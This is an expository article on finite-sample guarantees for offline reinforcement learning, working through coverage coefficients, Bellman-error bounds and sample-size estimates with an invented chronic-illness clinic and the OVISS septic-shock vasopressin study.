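# Finite-sample guarantees for offline reinforcement learning: what they assume and how informative they are

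## Learning a policy from a fixed record of past decisions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each choice brings an immediate reward and also affects later situations. Usually, a program learns by acting, observing the results and adjusting its decisions. In offline reinforcement learning, the program instead learns a new decision rule only from a fixed dataset of decisions that people or an older program made, along with their results. The new rule isn't used until training is over.

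A finite-sample guarantee is a theorem that limits how bad such a rule can be, except with some small probability, for a dataset of a stated size and under stated assumptions. Early theory mostly described what happens as the data grow indefinitely. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that this gives limited guidance to someone with a few thousand patient records.

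### Where trial and error costs too much

A program learning a board game can try bad moves without harming anyone. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) note that nobody has an accurate simulator of a patient, so a program learning to make medical decisions would have to experiment on real patients, and it would make its worst choices early. However, hospitals already record what their doctors do.

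In septic shock, for example, doctors give norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and may later add a second drug, vasopressin. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to learn and test a rule for when to start vasopressin. According to Lesnick's summary in the medical digest JournalFeed, the rule would start the drug in 87% of patients, while doctors had started it in 31%. Patients whose treatment happened to agree with the rule died less often (adjusted odds ratio 0.81). But the study did not use the rule to treat anyone, so a hospital deciding whether to adopt it would want to know how far such a figure can be trusted.

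The same problem arises in industrial control, where the risk is to machinery rather than patients. A program that experiments with a data centre's cooling can overheat the servers. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) lists safety during exploration among the obstacles to using reinforcement learning there, and also cites a report of 14–21% energy savings from an offline method in a working data centre. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes how safety became a separate constraint in this field, with controllers judged on thermal violations as well as power savings.

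### A clinic as a Markov decision process

Nearly all of the theorems model the situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has states s, actions a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). Its defining assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

In an invented example, a clinic sees patients with a chronic illness once a week. Each week the illness is either under control, which earns a reward of 1, or in a flare, which earns 0. When the illness is under control, the clinic changes nothing, and the illness stays under control the next week with probability 0.9. In a flare, the clinic can either wait or treat. The illness is under control by the next week with probability 0.3 if the clinic waits and 0.8 if it treats. Every patient is in a flare at the first visit.

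A policy, π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "Always treat a flare" is a policy, and so is "treat one flare in ten". The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If each step is a week and γ = 0.9, a reward seven weeks from now counts a little under half as much as the same reward today. The effective horizon, 1/(1-γ), is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter, which is 10 in this example. If rewards are between 0 and 1, 1/(1-γ) is also the largest possible return, Vmax.

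The value function V^π(s) is the return from starting in state s and following π. Its close relative Q^π(s, a) is the return from taking action a first and following π afterwards. Both satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V^π(s′)]

The value of a decision is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. For the policy that always treats, solving the equations gives a value of 9.01 under control and 7.91 in a flare. The flare value can be checked by hand: 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 9.01 + 0.2 × 7.91) = 7.91. Since patients arrive in a flare, 7.91 is also the policy's return.

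OVISS has the same parts. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, describe them for clinicians: 14 variables make up the patient's state, the discount factor is 0.99, a death carries a reward of −20, and each reduction in the norepinephrine dose earns +1. They raise two problems with this set-up that no theorem about J(π) would resolve. First, enough small rewards for lower doses can outweigh the penalty for a death, so a policy could have a high return and still be the wrong one. Second, the 14 current readings leave out trends and earlier treatment. The Markov assumption then fails, because two patients with identical readings count as the same state even if one is improving and the other is deteriorating.

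### What the log holds

Suppose the clinic has so far treated one flare in ten and waited in the rest. That is the behaviour policy, the policy that produced the data. Each row (s, a, r, s′) of the dataset records the patient's state, the clinic's action, the reward, and the state a week later.

To compare the old policy with a new one it helps to know where each of them spends its time. The occupancy d^π(s, a) is the discounted share of time that policy π spends in each state-action pair, scaled so that the shares add up to 1. For the clinic, up to rounding, the shares are these:

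| State and action | Current practice | Always treat |
|---|---|---|
| Under control | 62.4% | 79.1% |
| Flare, wait | 33.9% | 0% |
| Flare, treat | 3.8% | 20.9% |

The return J(π) is the average reward under the occupancy d^π, multiplied by 1/(1-γ). Current practice keeps patients well for 62.4% of discounted time and so has a return of 6.24, against 7.91 for always treating. The clinic does not know the return of always treating and has to estimate it from the log, but in a log of 1,000 rows in these proportions, only about 38 show a treated flare. Treated flares occur five and a half times as often under always treating as they do in the data. Ratios of this kind, called coverage coefficients, appear in most of the bounds in this field.

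How the rows were collected also matters. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, distinguishes data in which each row is an independent draw from a fixed distribution from data in which a behaviour policy produced whole trajectories, such as one patient's visits in order. Real logs contain trajectories, and twenty visits by one patient carry less information than single visits by twenty patients. Many theorems still assume independent rows because it simplifies the proofs; Jiang and Xie call this a standard simplification. The distinction can determine whether learning is feasible. Under one set of assumptions that Che tabulates, a reasonable amount of data is enough if it consists of whole trajectories, but no algorithm can always succeed with that much data if the rows may come from an arbitrary distribution.

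### Why held-out data is not enough

In supervised learning, where a program is trained on labelled examples, the result is easy to check. A developer can run the finished classifier on 10,000 labelled images held out from training and count its mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard result that Jiang and Xie use as their starting point, puts the true error rate within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the error rate on n held-out images, with probability at least 1-δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, that is 1.4 percentage points. The bound holds for any classifier, however poor, because the labels don't depend on the classifier's answers.

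A treatment log has no such labels. Each row records what followed the action the clinic took, not what would have followed the other action. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the whole field as answering "what if" questions, because a policy that improves on the data has to take a sequence of actions that the data do not show, even if they show each action separately.

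Keeping only the patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy throughout works for a single decision, but leaves too few patients when there are many decisions. If the old policy chose between two options at random with equal probability, only one history in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, would match over twenty decisions. Jiang and Xie show that the error bound for the basic method of reweighting whole histories contains this same exponential factor, which they call the curse of horizon. The Markov assumption avoids this problem. If only the current state matters, an analyst can join the second week of one patient to the third week of another, and the clinic example requires estimates for just three state-action pairs, whatever the number of weeks. Murray and colleagues' worry about the 14 variables is therefore serious, because when the state leaves out something important,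 the joined histories don't describe any possible patient.

Parts of different histories can be combined only if the log contains the relevant decisions. If the clinic had never treated a flare, the log would be consistent with any chance of recovery after treatment from 0 to 1, and the return of always treating could lie anywhere between 0 and 8.26. Always waiting earns 5.87, which is inside that range, so we couldn't tell from the log which policy is better. A million more rows from the same clinic would not narrow the range.

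This mismatch between the data and the situations in which the new policy will act is called distribution shift. It arises because new actions lead to states that the old policy seldom reached, and mistakes there can compound. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a 2011 result about plain imitation. Suppose a program learns from a log in which every action is the best one, and copies it wrongly with probability ε on states like those in the log. After one wrong step it may reach unfamiliar states and keep making mistakes until the end, so the worst-case number of mistakes over H steps grows as εH². If the program could instead collect the states that it reaches itself and have an expert label them, the growth would be εH. For H = 50 and ε = 0.01, that is 25 against 0.5. Many problems lead to fewer mistakes than these worst cases, for instance when a wrong step is easy to undo.

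The other cause is the search for the best policy. If the clinic had tried five more drugs on four flares each, and each drug worked half the time, the chance that at least one had a perfect record would be about 28%. An algorithm that picks the highest estimate would then pick a drug with a perfect record. The more options the algorithm searches through, and the less data it has on each, the more its choice depends on luck. The standard remedy is pessimism, which ranks policies by a cautious lower estimate of their return.

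### Four kinds of promise

Theorems in this field offer four different things, each with a small probability of failure δ:

- An accurate estimate. For a given policy π, the estimated return is within ε of J(π). Estimating a return from another policy's data is off-policy evaluation.
- A small gap to a comparator. The learned policy's return is at most ε below that of some reference policy, usually the optimal one or the best one that the data cover. Chen and colleagues and Che both take the gap to the optimal policy as their measure of success.
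- No loss against a baseline. The learned policy's return is at least that of the existing policy minus a tolerance ζ, which is the aim of safe policy improvement.
- A limit on cost. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, such as a side effect or an overheated rack, and the learned policy's expected total cost stays under a set limit.

These guarantees are easy to confuse, but a buyer of such a system should distinguish them. Suppose a theorem guarantees the clinic a policy whose return is within 2 of the optimal policy's. Always treating is optimal here, with a return of 7.91, so the learned policy could have a return as low as 5.91, which is worse than that of the clinic's current policy. The clinic could guarantee no loss by keeping its current policy. If the only cost is the side effects of treatment, it could meet any cost limit by never treating anybody. A policy can also be bad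 even if its return is estimated accurately.

If the comparator is the existing policy, a small-gap guarantee is also a no-loss guarantee with ζ = ε. If the estimates are within ε of the true values for every candidate policy at once, the policy with the highest estimate is at most 2ε worse than the best candidate, since its estimate may be ε too high and the best candidate's ε too low. Accuracy for one policy fixed in advance does not guarantee this, because the highest of many estimates may be high by luck, as with the drugs above.

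The medical studies mostly report the first of the four quantities, an estimated return. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, for example, learned a steroid-dosing policy from one hospital database, with 3,070 patients for training and testing. It found a higher expected return for the policy than for the clinicians, both in that database and among 372 patients from a second one. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* lists among the main difficulties of the method that confidence in a policy's evaluation is low when the policy differs greatly from clinicians' practice. In OVISS, at least 56 of every 100 patients would get vasopressin under the learned rule but did not get it from their doctors.

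### What the probability refers to

In the phrase "with probability at least 1-δ", the probability refers to the randomness in the dataset, so δ = 0.05 does not mean that 95% of future patients will do well. Suppose 1,000 identical clinics each run the same algorithm on their own log of 1,000 visits. The logs differ by chance, so the learned policies differ too, and the inequality in the theorem fails for at most 50 of the clinics on average. In a clinic where it fails, every patient gets the inferior policy until someone notices.

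J(π) is an average over patients, so a guarantee about it does not guarantee any one patient's outcome. Even under the best policy for the invented clinic, known exactly rather than learned, one in five patients who come in with a flare still have it a week later. A guarantee about individual outcomes would have to cover the spread of the return, and most of these theorems cover only its mean.

In Hoeffding's inequality, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 makes the interval only about 50% wider. A very small δ is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe, especially as δ covers only bad luck in the draw of the data. The theorem does not apply if the Markov assumption is false, if next year's patients differ from last year's, or if hidden causes affected both treatment and outcome. OVISS, for example, had no record of whether patients got the right antibiotics in time. Murray and colleagues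 read its sensitivity analysis as showing that an unrecorded factor associated with both vasopressin and survival by about 46% each could explain the whole apparent benefit. A larger sample of the same records would not rule that out.

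## How a finite-sample theorem is built

Many proofs in this field share three steps. They bound an error on the data, carry that error over to the situations the new policy would meet, and convert it into an error in the return. Jiang and Xie go through these steps for Bellman residual minimisation, a method that searches a set of candidate value functions for the one that comes closest to satisfying the Bellman equation. Their result is that, with probability at least 1-δ, the estimated return of a policy π differs from J(π) by at most

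c × Vmax/(1-γ) × √(C ln(|F|/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of rows in the log, |F| is the number of candidate functions, C is the coverage coefficient of π, and c is a constant whose value the article does not specify. The bound applies only to a single policy chosen before anyone looks at the data.

### The error on the data

A candidate f assigns a value to every state-action pair. Its Bellman error at a pair is that value minus the value the Bellman equation gives when f is used to evaluate the next state. Only the true value function Q^π has zero error everywhere.

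For the policy of always treating in the invented clinic, suppose a candidate assigns 10 to a week under control, 8 to a treated flare and 7.74 to an untreated flare. For a patient under control, the Bellman equation gives 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8) = 9.82, so the error is 0.18. The same calculation gives 8.64 for a treated flare and 7.74 for an untreated one, so the errors are -0.64 and zero.

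These sums use the true probabilities, which the clinic doesn't know. Each row of its log shows one next state, whereas the equation averages over all next states. Squaring the difference row by row therefore adds noise, and the amount depends on the candidate. For the true value function of always treating, the noise averages 0.16 on treated flares, even though the Bellman error there is zero. A candidate that gives both states the same value has no such noise, so a naive comparison favours flat candidates. (In supervised learning, label noise is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the ranking.) Jiang and Xie use a correction from 2008 that estimates the noise and subtracts it. The correction works if the class F satisfies Bellman completeness, a strong assumption about value functions.

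With the correction in place, a concentration inequality limits how far averages over the log can differ from the true averages. The selected candidate's root-mean-square Bellman error under the data distribution is then at most a constant times Vmax √(ln(|F|/δ)/n). The bound includes Vmax because values can lie anywhere between 0 and Vmax, and averages of more widely spread quantities need more data to converge.

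The logarithm comes from the search. An inequality like Hoeffding's covers one function fixed in advance, but this method picks the function that looks best among many, so the proof has to cover all candidates at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. If the inequality fails for each of a million candidates with probability at most 1 in 20 million, the total is at most 0.05. The data needed grow only logarithmically with the number of candidates because the chance of a large deviation falls exponentially as the data grow. ln(|F|/δ) is 3.0 for a single candidate and 16.8 for a million, so searching a million candidates takes only 5.6 times as much data.

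The choice of inequality also affects how much data is needed. For this step Jiang and Xie cite *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), whose proof relies on Bernstein's inequality. Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, Bernstein's uses the variance as well as the range. The variance of a squared error is small when the error is small, so the estimates are more precise for candidates close to the truth. The squared error therefore falls in proportion to 1/n, and the error in proportion to 1/√n. With Hoeffding's inequality alone, halving the error would take sixteen times as much data instead of four.

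### From the log to the policy

A small Bellman error on the data is of little use if the new policy π mostly visits other state-action pairs. Suppose π visits each pair at most C times as often as it appears in the data. Then the mean squared Bellman error under π is at most C times that on the data, because each pair's weight in the average grows by at most a factor of C. The root mean squared error is therefore at most √C times as large.

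This works only because squared errors cannot be negative. Without squaring, positive and negative errors might cancel when averaged over the distribution of the logged data but not over the new policy's.

In the clinic, C is 5.5, the ratio found earlier for treated flares. The candidate above has a root-mean-square error of 0.19 on the data, so its error under always treating can be at most 0.19 × √5.5 = 0.44. The actual error is 0.33. The bound is higher because it multiplies all squared errors by 5.5, even those for weeks under control, which become only 1.27 times as common.

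### From Bellman errors to the return

The last step is an exact identity. Write f₀, f₁, f₂ for the candidate's values at a patient's first, second and third visits. The average Bellman error at the first visit is the average of f₀ - r₀ - γf₁, and similarly for later ones. Discounting each visit's error and adding them up gives

(f₀ - r₀ - γf₁) + γ(f₁ - r₁ - γf₂) + γ²(f₂ - r₂ - γf₃) + … = f₀ - (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

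Every f after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes. What remains is the predicted return minus the return the patient actually had. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1-γ), while occupancies add up to 1. On average over patients, therefore,

predicted return - J(π) = 1/(1-γ) × (average Bellman error under the occupancy of π)

For the clinic's candidate, the average is 0.7912 × 0.18 - 0.2088 × 0.64 = 0.0088. Multiplying by 10 gives 0.088, the difference between the candidate's prediction of 8 for a patient arriving in a flare and the true value of 7.91.

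Together, the three steps guarantee only that the error is at most 10 × 0.44 = 4.4, about fifty times the actual error. Most of the gap comes from replacing the plain average, in which the two errors nearly cancel, with the root mean square, which ignores their signs. If both errors had been positive, the prediction would have been off by 2.8, much closer to the bound. Jiang and Xie remark that this replacement can be surprisingly loose, and some refined versions of the coverage coefficient avoid it.

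### How much data the bound requires

The formula contains the horizon twice, because Vmax is also 1/(1-γ). One factor comes from the range of the values in the concentration step, and the other from the telescoping sum, in which a small error at every step accumulates over the whole effective horizon. Solving for the amount of data that brings the bound down to an error of ε, with c set to 1, gives

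n = C ln(|F|/δ) × (Vmax / ((1-γ)ε))²

When γ = 0.99, returns lie between 0 and 100. With C = 10, a million candidate functions, δ = 0.05 and an error of 10, n is 10 × 16.8 × (100 × 100/10)², or about 170 million transitions. The table changes one of these settings at a time, except in its last row.

| Setting | Transitions needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 168 million |
| δ = 0.0005 | 214 million |
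| A billion candidate functions | 237 million |
| Error of 5 instead of 10 | 672 million |
| C = 1, the smallest possible value | 17 million |
| All networks with a million 32-bit parameters | 222 trillion |
| γ = 0.9, error of 1 on a scale of 0 to 10 | 1.7 million |

Requiring a tiny failure probability increases the necessary sample size only slightly, and so does a thousandfold increase in the number of candidates. A longer horizon increases it far more. In the last row, the error is still a tenth of the scale, so one of the two horizon factors cancels, but the other accounts for the whole hundredfold difference.

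The row for neural networks counts every parameter setting as a separate function. This is crude because many settings give nearly the same function, and proofs can often count groups of similar functions instead. Jiang and Xie report that the finer complexity measures from deep learning theory have been hard to use here. Another difficulty is that the labels in ordinary regression are independent of each other, but here the target for each data point is r + γf(s′), and f may have been fitted earlier to the same data, so the targets may not be independent. Theorists often avoid this problem by assuming fresh data for every round of fitting.

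OVISS, which also used a discount factor of 0.99, had 14,453 patients, so each would have to supply about 11,600 transitions to reach 168 million. With fewer than 1.7 million transitions in total, the bound exceeds 100 and is vacuous. The estimate itself could still be accurate, because the theorem gives an amount of data that is sufficient for every MDP satisfying its assumptions, and a particular problem may need far less.

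Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, distinguish such worst-case bounds from instance-dependent ones, which shrink when the problem is easy. In the clinic, for example, Vmax is 10, but under the policy of always treating, the next state's value is either 7.91 or 9.01. A bound that used the spread between these values in place of Vmax could be much smaller.

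Choosing a policy is harder than evaluating one, and Yin and colleagues treat the two as separate tasks. If the algorithm picks the policy with the highest estimated return, the union bound must also cover all the candidate policies. The logarithm becomes ln(|F||Π|/δ), where |Π| is the number of candidates, and equals 30.6 for a million of them. To keep the chosen policy's return within 10 of the best candidate's, every estimate must be accurate to within 5, which brings the number of transitions required to about 1.2 billion. C must also be the largest coefficient of any candidate, so one badly covered policy can make the guarantee useless for the whole set.

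### What O-notation hides

All of these numbers assume that c is 1. Theorists usually write such results in O-notation. Chen and colleagues use the standard definition, in which an error is O(g) if it is at most a universal constant times g. "Universal" means that the constant is the same for every horizon, accuracy and number of states, but it can still be enormous. Õ-notation also drops logarithmic factors, so δ may disappear from the formula.

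*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives explicit constants for the concentration step. If the function class has no approximation error, they add up to √231 + √139, or about 27. The amount of data required grows with the square of this sum, which is about 730, so the requirement rises from 170 million transitions to about 120 billion. With only 170 million, the bound on the error is 270 on a scale that ends at 100. The proof rounds up in places (at one point 4 + 2√5, which is about 8.5, becomes 9), so a more careful argument would probably lower the constant. Until someone supplies that argument, the figure of 170 million only illustrates the formula and is not a guaranteed sample size.

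Authors sometimes include quantities that vary with the problem in a bound's constant. Jiang and Xie criticise the custom, common in neighbouring fields, of showing only how a bound depends on ε and treating everything else as fixed. Under that custom, reweighting whole histories looks acceptable, even though its "constant" would be about a million in the earlier example of twenty decisions.

A sample-size condition is also easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues write that much of the earlier literature could establish sharp guarantees only when the number of samples exceeded an enormous threshold. Below that threshold, the stated formula doesn't apply.

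### Rates and bounds that can be evaluated

A rate describes how an error shrinks as the data grow. Rates help with comparing methods and with planning. At a rate of 1/√n, for example, four times as much data halves the bound. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, treats most results in the field as a product of coverage, complexity of the problem, a power of the horizon, 1/ε² and ln(1/δ). He presents this as a reading aid rather than a theorem, and uses it to find which factor makes a guarantee vacuous. A hospital cannot use a rate to determine whether a policy's return is above 6.

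Calculating a numerical value for the bound requires the coverage coefficient C as well as explicit constants. C depends on how often the new policy would visit each state, which in turn depends on unknown transition probabilities. If there is only one decision and no later states, an analyst can find C by counting how often the log contains each action, but for a sequence of decisions the analyst usually has to assume a value. The reliability of a bound fixed in advance, like the one above, then depends on that assumption.

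Jiang and Xie also describe a bound that an analyst could compute from the data without knowing C. The analyst keeps every candidate function whose measured Bellman error is below a threshold, chosen so that the true value function is very likely to be among them. The lowest and highest returns that the remaining candidates predict then enclose J(π). Poor coverage leaves very different candidates in the set and makes the interval wide, but the analyst can see how wide it is. The method needs an explicit threshold and a function class that contains the true value function. For a large class, searching through all the candidates may also take too much computing time.

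The clinic is small enough for a direct version of this calculation. Suppose its 1,000 rows include 624 weeks under control and 38 treated flares. The patient stayed well after 562 of those weeks, and 30 of the flares cleared up. Hoeffding's inequality, with a failure probability of 0.025 for each frequency, gives a chance of staying well between 0.84 and 0.96 and a chance of recovery after treatment of at least 0.55. The return of always treating is then between 6.7 and 8.7, whereas the general formula with c = 1 and a thousand candidate functions allows an error of 23 on a scale of 0 to 10.

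Much of this difference arises because the direct calculation uses the fact that only two probabilities matter, while the general formula also applies to problems with millions of states. But the computed interval also depends on the data in the log. If the log had contained only four treated flares, three of them successful, the interval would have run from about 0.4 to 8.7, and the clinic would have known that it had learned almost nothing.

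For programs that learn while acting, Steier describes a similar device called a policy certificate. It uses the data collected so far to bound how far the current policy falls short of the optimum. He recommends deploying a policy only once its certificate is below the tolerance.

### What the sampling has to be like

Both kinds of bound depend on assumptions about how the data were generated. The concentration step assumes that the n rows are independent draws. If 1,000 rows come from 50 patients with 20 visits each, and each patient's visits are nearly identical, the log contains about as much information as 50 independent observations. The correct bound would then be about √20, or 4.5, times as wide as the formula gives. Some proofs allow for this dependence, but the other assumptions are harder to remove.

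The Markov assumption has to hold for the recorded state. If it doesn't, an analyst could in principle make it hold by using a patient's entire history as the state. But the coverage coefficient then compares the probabilities of whole histories, which brings back the exponential factor that the Markov assumption had removed. Always treating is ten times as likely as current practice to treat any given flare, so the ratio is 1,000 for a history with three treated flares and rises tenfold with each further one.

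No unrecorded factor may influence both the choice of action and the outcome. Suppose that treatment has no effect in a second clinic, where a quarter of flares are mild. Mild flares clear up within a week with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.2. Each week, chance alone determines whether a flare is mild. The doctors can see which flares are mild and treat only some of those, or one flare in ten overall, but the log doesn't record severity. In the log, 80% of treated flares and 30% of untreated ones clear up, as in the original clinic, where treatment works. The two clinics produce statistically identical data, so no method could tell them apart, however many rows the log had. Every sound estimate of the return from always treating would approach 7.91, but the true return in the second clinic is 6.24, the same as under current practice.

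Finally, the environment must stay as it was when the data were collected. This requirement is separate from distribution shift, which the coverage coefficient accounts for. Yin and colleagues give the example of recommendations that change what users later want. A theorem can cover this case if the recorded state includes those preferences, but none of these bounds covers a change in the transition probabilities themselves. If a resistant form of the illness appeared after the clinic's log ended, and treated flares cleared up no more often than untreated ones, the return of always treating would fall to 5.87, well below the computed interval of 6.7 to 8.7. More rows from before the change would only narrow the interval around the old value.

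## What the data must cover

If the new policy had produced the log itself, the bound above would need only 1/C of the data that it needs now. For a policy π, the most common version of the coefficient C is the largest density ratio:

C_π = max over all (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a)

Here d^D is the share of each state-action pair in the log. If π visits a pair that the log lacks, C is infinite. A pair missing from both counts as zero. The shares under π and the shares in the log each add up to 1, so C is never below 1, and it equals 1 only when the two sets are identical. With one state and one decision, C is 1 divided by the fraction of log rows that contain the action π chooses, so an action that appears in one row out of twenty gives a C of 20.

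In the invented clinic, C is 5.5 for the policy of always treating. Some methods need stronger coverage than C measures. Fitted-Q evaluation repeatedly refits a value function to its own previous output, and Jiang and Xie explain that the proof of its guarantee requires the log to cover each step of the new policy separately. Every patient is in a flare and gets treated at the first visit, but treated flares make up only 3.8% of the log, so the coefficient for that step is 27.

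### Ten correct moves

Suppose a task requires ten correct moves in a row, each a choice between two actions, and a wrong move leads to a dead end. If the behaviour policy picks each action half the time, it reaches the final state once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average. A policy that always moves correctly reaches it every time. Both arrive at the same step, so discounting affects them equally, and the ratio of their occupancies of that state is exactly 1,024.

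The earlier formula required 168 million transitions for C = 10. With everything else unchanged, it requires 17 billion for C = 1,024. Random attempts rarely reach the end, so a log of 1,000 has a 38% chance of containing none that do.

The coefficient C doubles with each additional move, but it is much smaller when the behaviour policy is competent. If the policy chose correctly nine times in ten, C would be 2.9 for ten moves, but still 194 for fifty.

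C depends on the environment as well as the two policies. If both actions always led to the same next state, C would be 2, because the random policy would reach every state that the correct one reaches, but the factor for reweighting whole histories would still be 1,024.

### Actions that nobody logged

If the clinic had never treated a flare, C would be infinite for the policy of always treating. Steier concludes that when C is infinite, consistent policy improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

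However, the largest ratio does not depend on how often the policy uses the missing action. If a policy treats one flare in a hundred and the log contains no treatment, its coefficient is also infinite. But treated flares would take up only 0.4% of the policy's time, and its return would lie between 5.85 and 5.93 however well the treatment worked (taking the other probabilities as known). For such cases, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, mention a relaxation that limits the ratio only on a subset of the pairs and allows separately for the small share of time that the policy spends outside it.

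### Versions that follow the proof more closely

The proof in the previous section replaces the plain average of the Bellman errors under π with their root mean square, then moves from π to the log, which introduces a factor of √C. Jiang and Xie describe two coefficients that make these steps tighter.

The squared-error version, C^sq, improves only the step that bounds error under π by error on the log. It is the largest ratio of mean squared Bellman error under π to mean squared Bellman error on the log, over all candidate functions f in the class F. It therefore allows only for error patterns that some candidate in F has, while the density ratio allows for any pattern.

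The averaged version, C^avg, has the square of the plain average under π in the numerator, so it covers both replacements at once and lets positive and negative errors cancel.

For the clinic's candidate function from the previous section, the squared-error ratio is 3.1 and the averaged ratio is 0.002. The density ratio gives a bound of 4.4 on the error in the return. Replacing it with the squared-error ratio lowers the bound to 3.3, and replacing it with the averaged ratio lowers the bound to 0.088, which is the true error. But we don't know in advance which candidate the algorithm will select, so each coefficient has to use the worst candidate in F.

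If F is so rich that any pattern of errors is possible, C^avg becomes the average squared density ratio over the logged data. For the clinic this is 2.2, so the bound requires about 60% less data than with C = 5.5. Jiang and Xie attribute this improvement to both versions, but only the averaged one has it, because a candidate that is wrong only about treated flares already raises C^sq to 5.5. For the chain of ten moves with γ = 0.9, the averaged version is 446 instead of 1,024, which is still very large.

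### Coverage through features

Much larger reductions are possible when the candidate functions have a simple structure. A feature vector φ(s, a) describes a state-action pair by a few numbers, such as a constant and the dose of a drug. A linear class consists of all weighted sums of these numbers. If the class satisfies Bellman completeness, the Bellman errors are also weighted sums of the features. An error at one dose then implies errors at other doses, and the log may contain those doses.

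Write Σ_D for the average of φφᵀ over the log, Σ_π for the same average under π, and φ̄ for the mean feature vector under π. Jiang and Xie give these limits:

C^sq ≤ max over all weight vectors u of (uᵀ Σ_π u) / (uᵀ Σ_D u)

C^avg ≤ φ̄ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ φ̄

C^sq is finite only if the logged data vary in every direction of feature space that the new policy uses, whereas C^avg requires variation only in the direction φ̄.

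One example is a single dosing decision in which the expected outcome is a straight-line function of the dose. In the log, half the patients received nothing and half received 2 mg. A new policy would give everybody 1 mg. The density ratio is infinite because nobody in the log received 1 mg, but both feature-based coefficients equal 1 because the expected outcome at 1 mg is halfway between those at 0 and 2 mg. For a policy that always gives x mg, the formula becomes 1 + (x − 1)². This equals 5 for 3 mg and 10 for 4 mg, so extrapolating beyond the logged doses is possible but needs more data.

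The two versions differ when the example is reversed. If every patient in the log received 1 mg, and the new policy gives half of them nothing and the other half 2 mg, then C^avg is 1 and C^sq is infinite. The average outcome under the new policy equals the outcome at 1 mg, so the log determines the return, but the log doesn't show whether higher doses help or harm. A finite C^avg is therefore enough for estimating a return, but a theorem that also guarantees a correct value function needs a finite C^sq.

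These small numbers depend entirely on the straight-line assumption. If the drug is toxic above 2.5 mg, the coefficient for 3 mg is still 5, but the estimate is wrong no matter how much data the log contains.

### Every policy, or only one

Each coefficient so far is defined for a single policy. A theorem about an algorithm that searches for a good policy also needs an assumption about which policies the log covers.

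The most demanding condition requires every state-action pair to make up at least some minimum share of the log, d_m. C is then at most 1/d_m for every policy, since no policy can spend more than all of its time in one pair. Yin, Bai and Wang (2020), in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with H steps and define d_m as the smallest positive share of any pair at any single step. They find that about H³/(d_m ε²) logged episodes are enough to learn a policy within ε of the optimum, ignoring logarithmic factors, and prove a matching lower bound. With 1,000 states and ten actions, d_m cannot exceed 1 in 10,000. For ten steps and an error of 1 on a scale of 0 to 10, the formula then gives 10 million episodes even if the log covers every pair equally.

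All-policy coverage instead limits the largest C_π over all candidate policies. Rashidinejad and colleagues trace conditions of this type to Rémi Munos, whose 2007 analysis bounded density ratios. His 2003 condition was even stricter and also required the data to be exploratory over states. Later authors used several variants, some of which limited the ratio at every time step.

The proofs assumed coverage of every candidate policy for a technical reason. Suppose an algorithm learns a value function and then chooses the action with the highest value in each state. The resulting policy may fall short of the optimal one because the value function underestimates the optimal policy or overestimates the chosen one. Bounding the first error requires coverage of the optimal policy. Bounding the second requires coverage of the chosen policy, which depends on the data and could be any candidate.

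By 2021, theorists had shown that pessimistic algorithms can avoid the second requirement. Rashidinejad and colleagues assumed single-policy coverage, which limits C only for the comparator. They call this coefficient C* when the comparator is the optimal policy. If the log comes from an expert who acts optimally, C* is 1. Even then, the minimum-share condition can be very demanding. If the expert meets a particular complication in one row out of 10,000, 1/d_m is at least 10,000.

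The table compares the conditions in three cases. In the second, the clinic could also prescribe a drug it has never tried, but the comparator is still the policy of always prescribing the old drug. The chain uses γ = 0.9.

| Coefficient | Clinic | Clinic with an untried drug | Ten-move chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse of the smallest share | 27 | Infinite | 26,000 |
| All-policy density ratio | 5.5 | Infinite | 1,024 |
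| Single-policy density ratio | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1,024 |
| Single-policy, averaged version | 2.2 | 2.2 | 446 |

Single-policy coverage helps a great deal when the log lacks options that the comparator doesn't use. It doesn't help with the chain, where the comparator visits states that rarely appear in the log. But a theorem can compare the learned policy with any policy that the log covers well, not just an optimal one, although a guarantee of matching a mediocre policy is weaker.

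Some dependence on C* is unavoidable. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for a single decision and C* of at least 2, no algorithm can guarantee an expected gap smaller than a constant times √(C*/N) from N rows. For MDPs with S states, the corresponding limit is of the order

S / ((1-γ)² N) + √( S (C* − 1) / ((1-γ)³ N) )

When C* is 1, the second term disappears and the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N, because copying the logged actions is enough.

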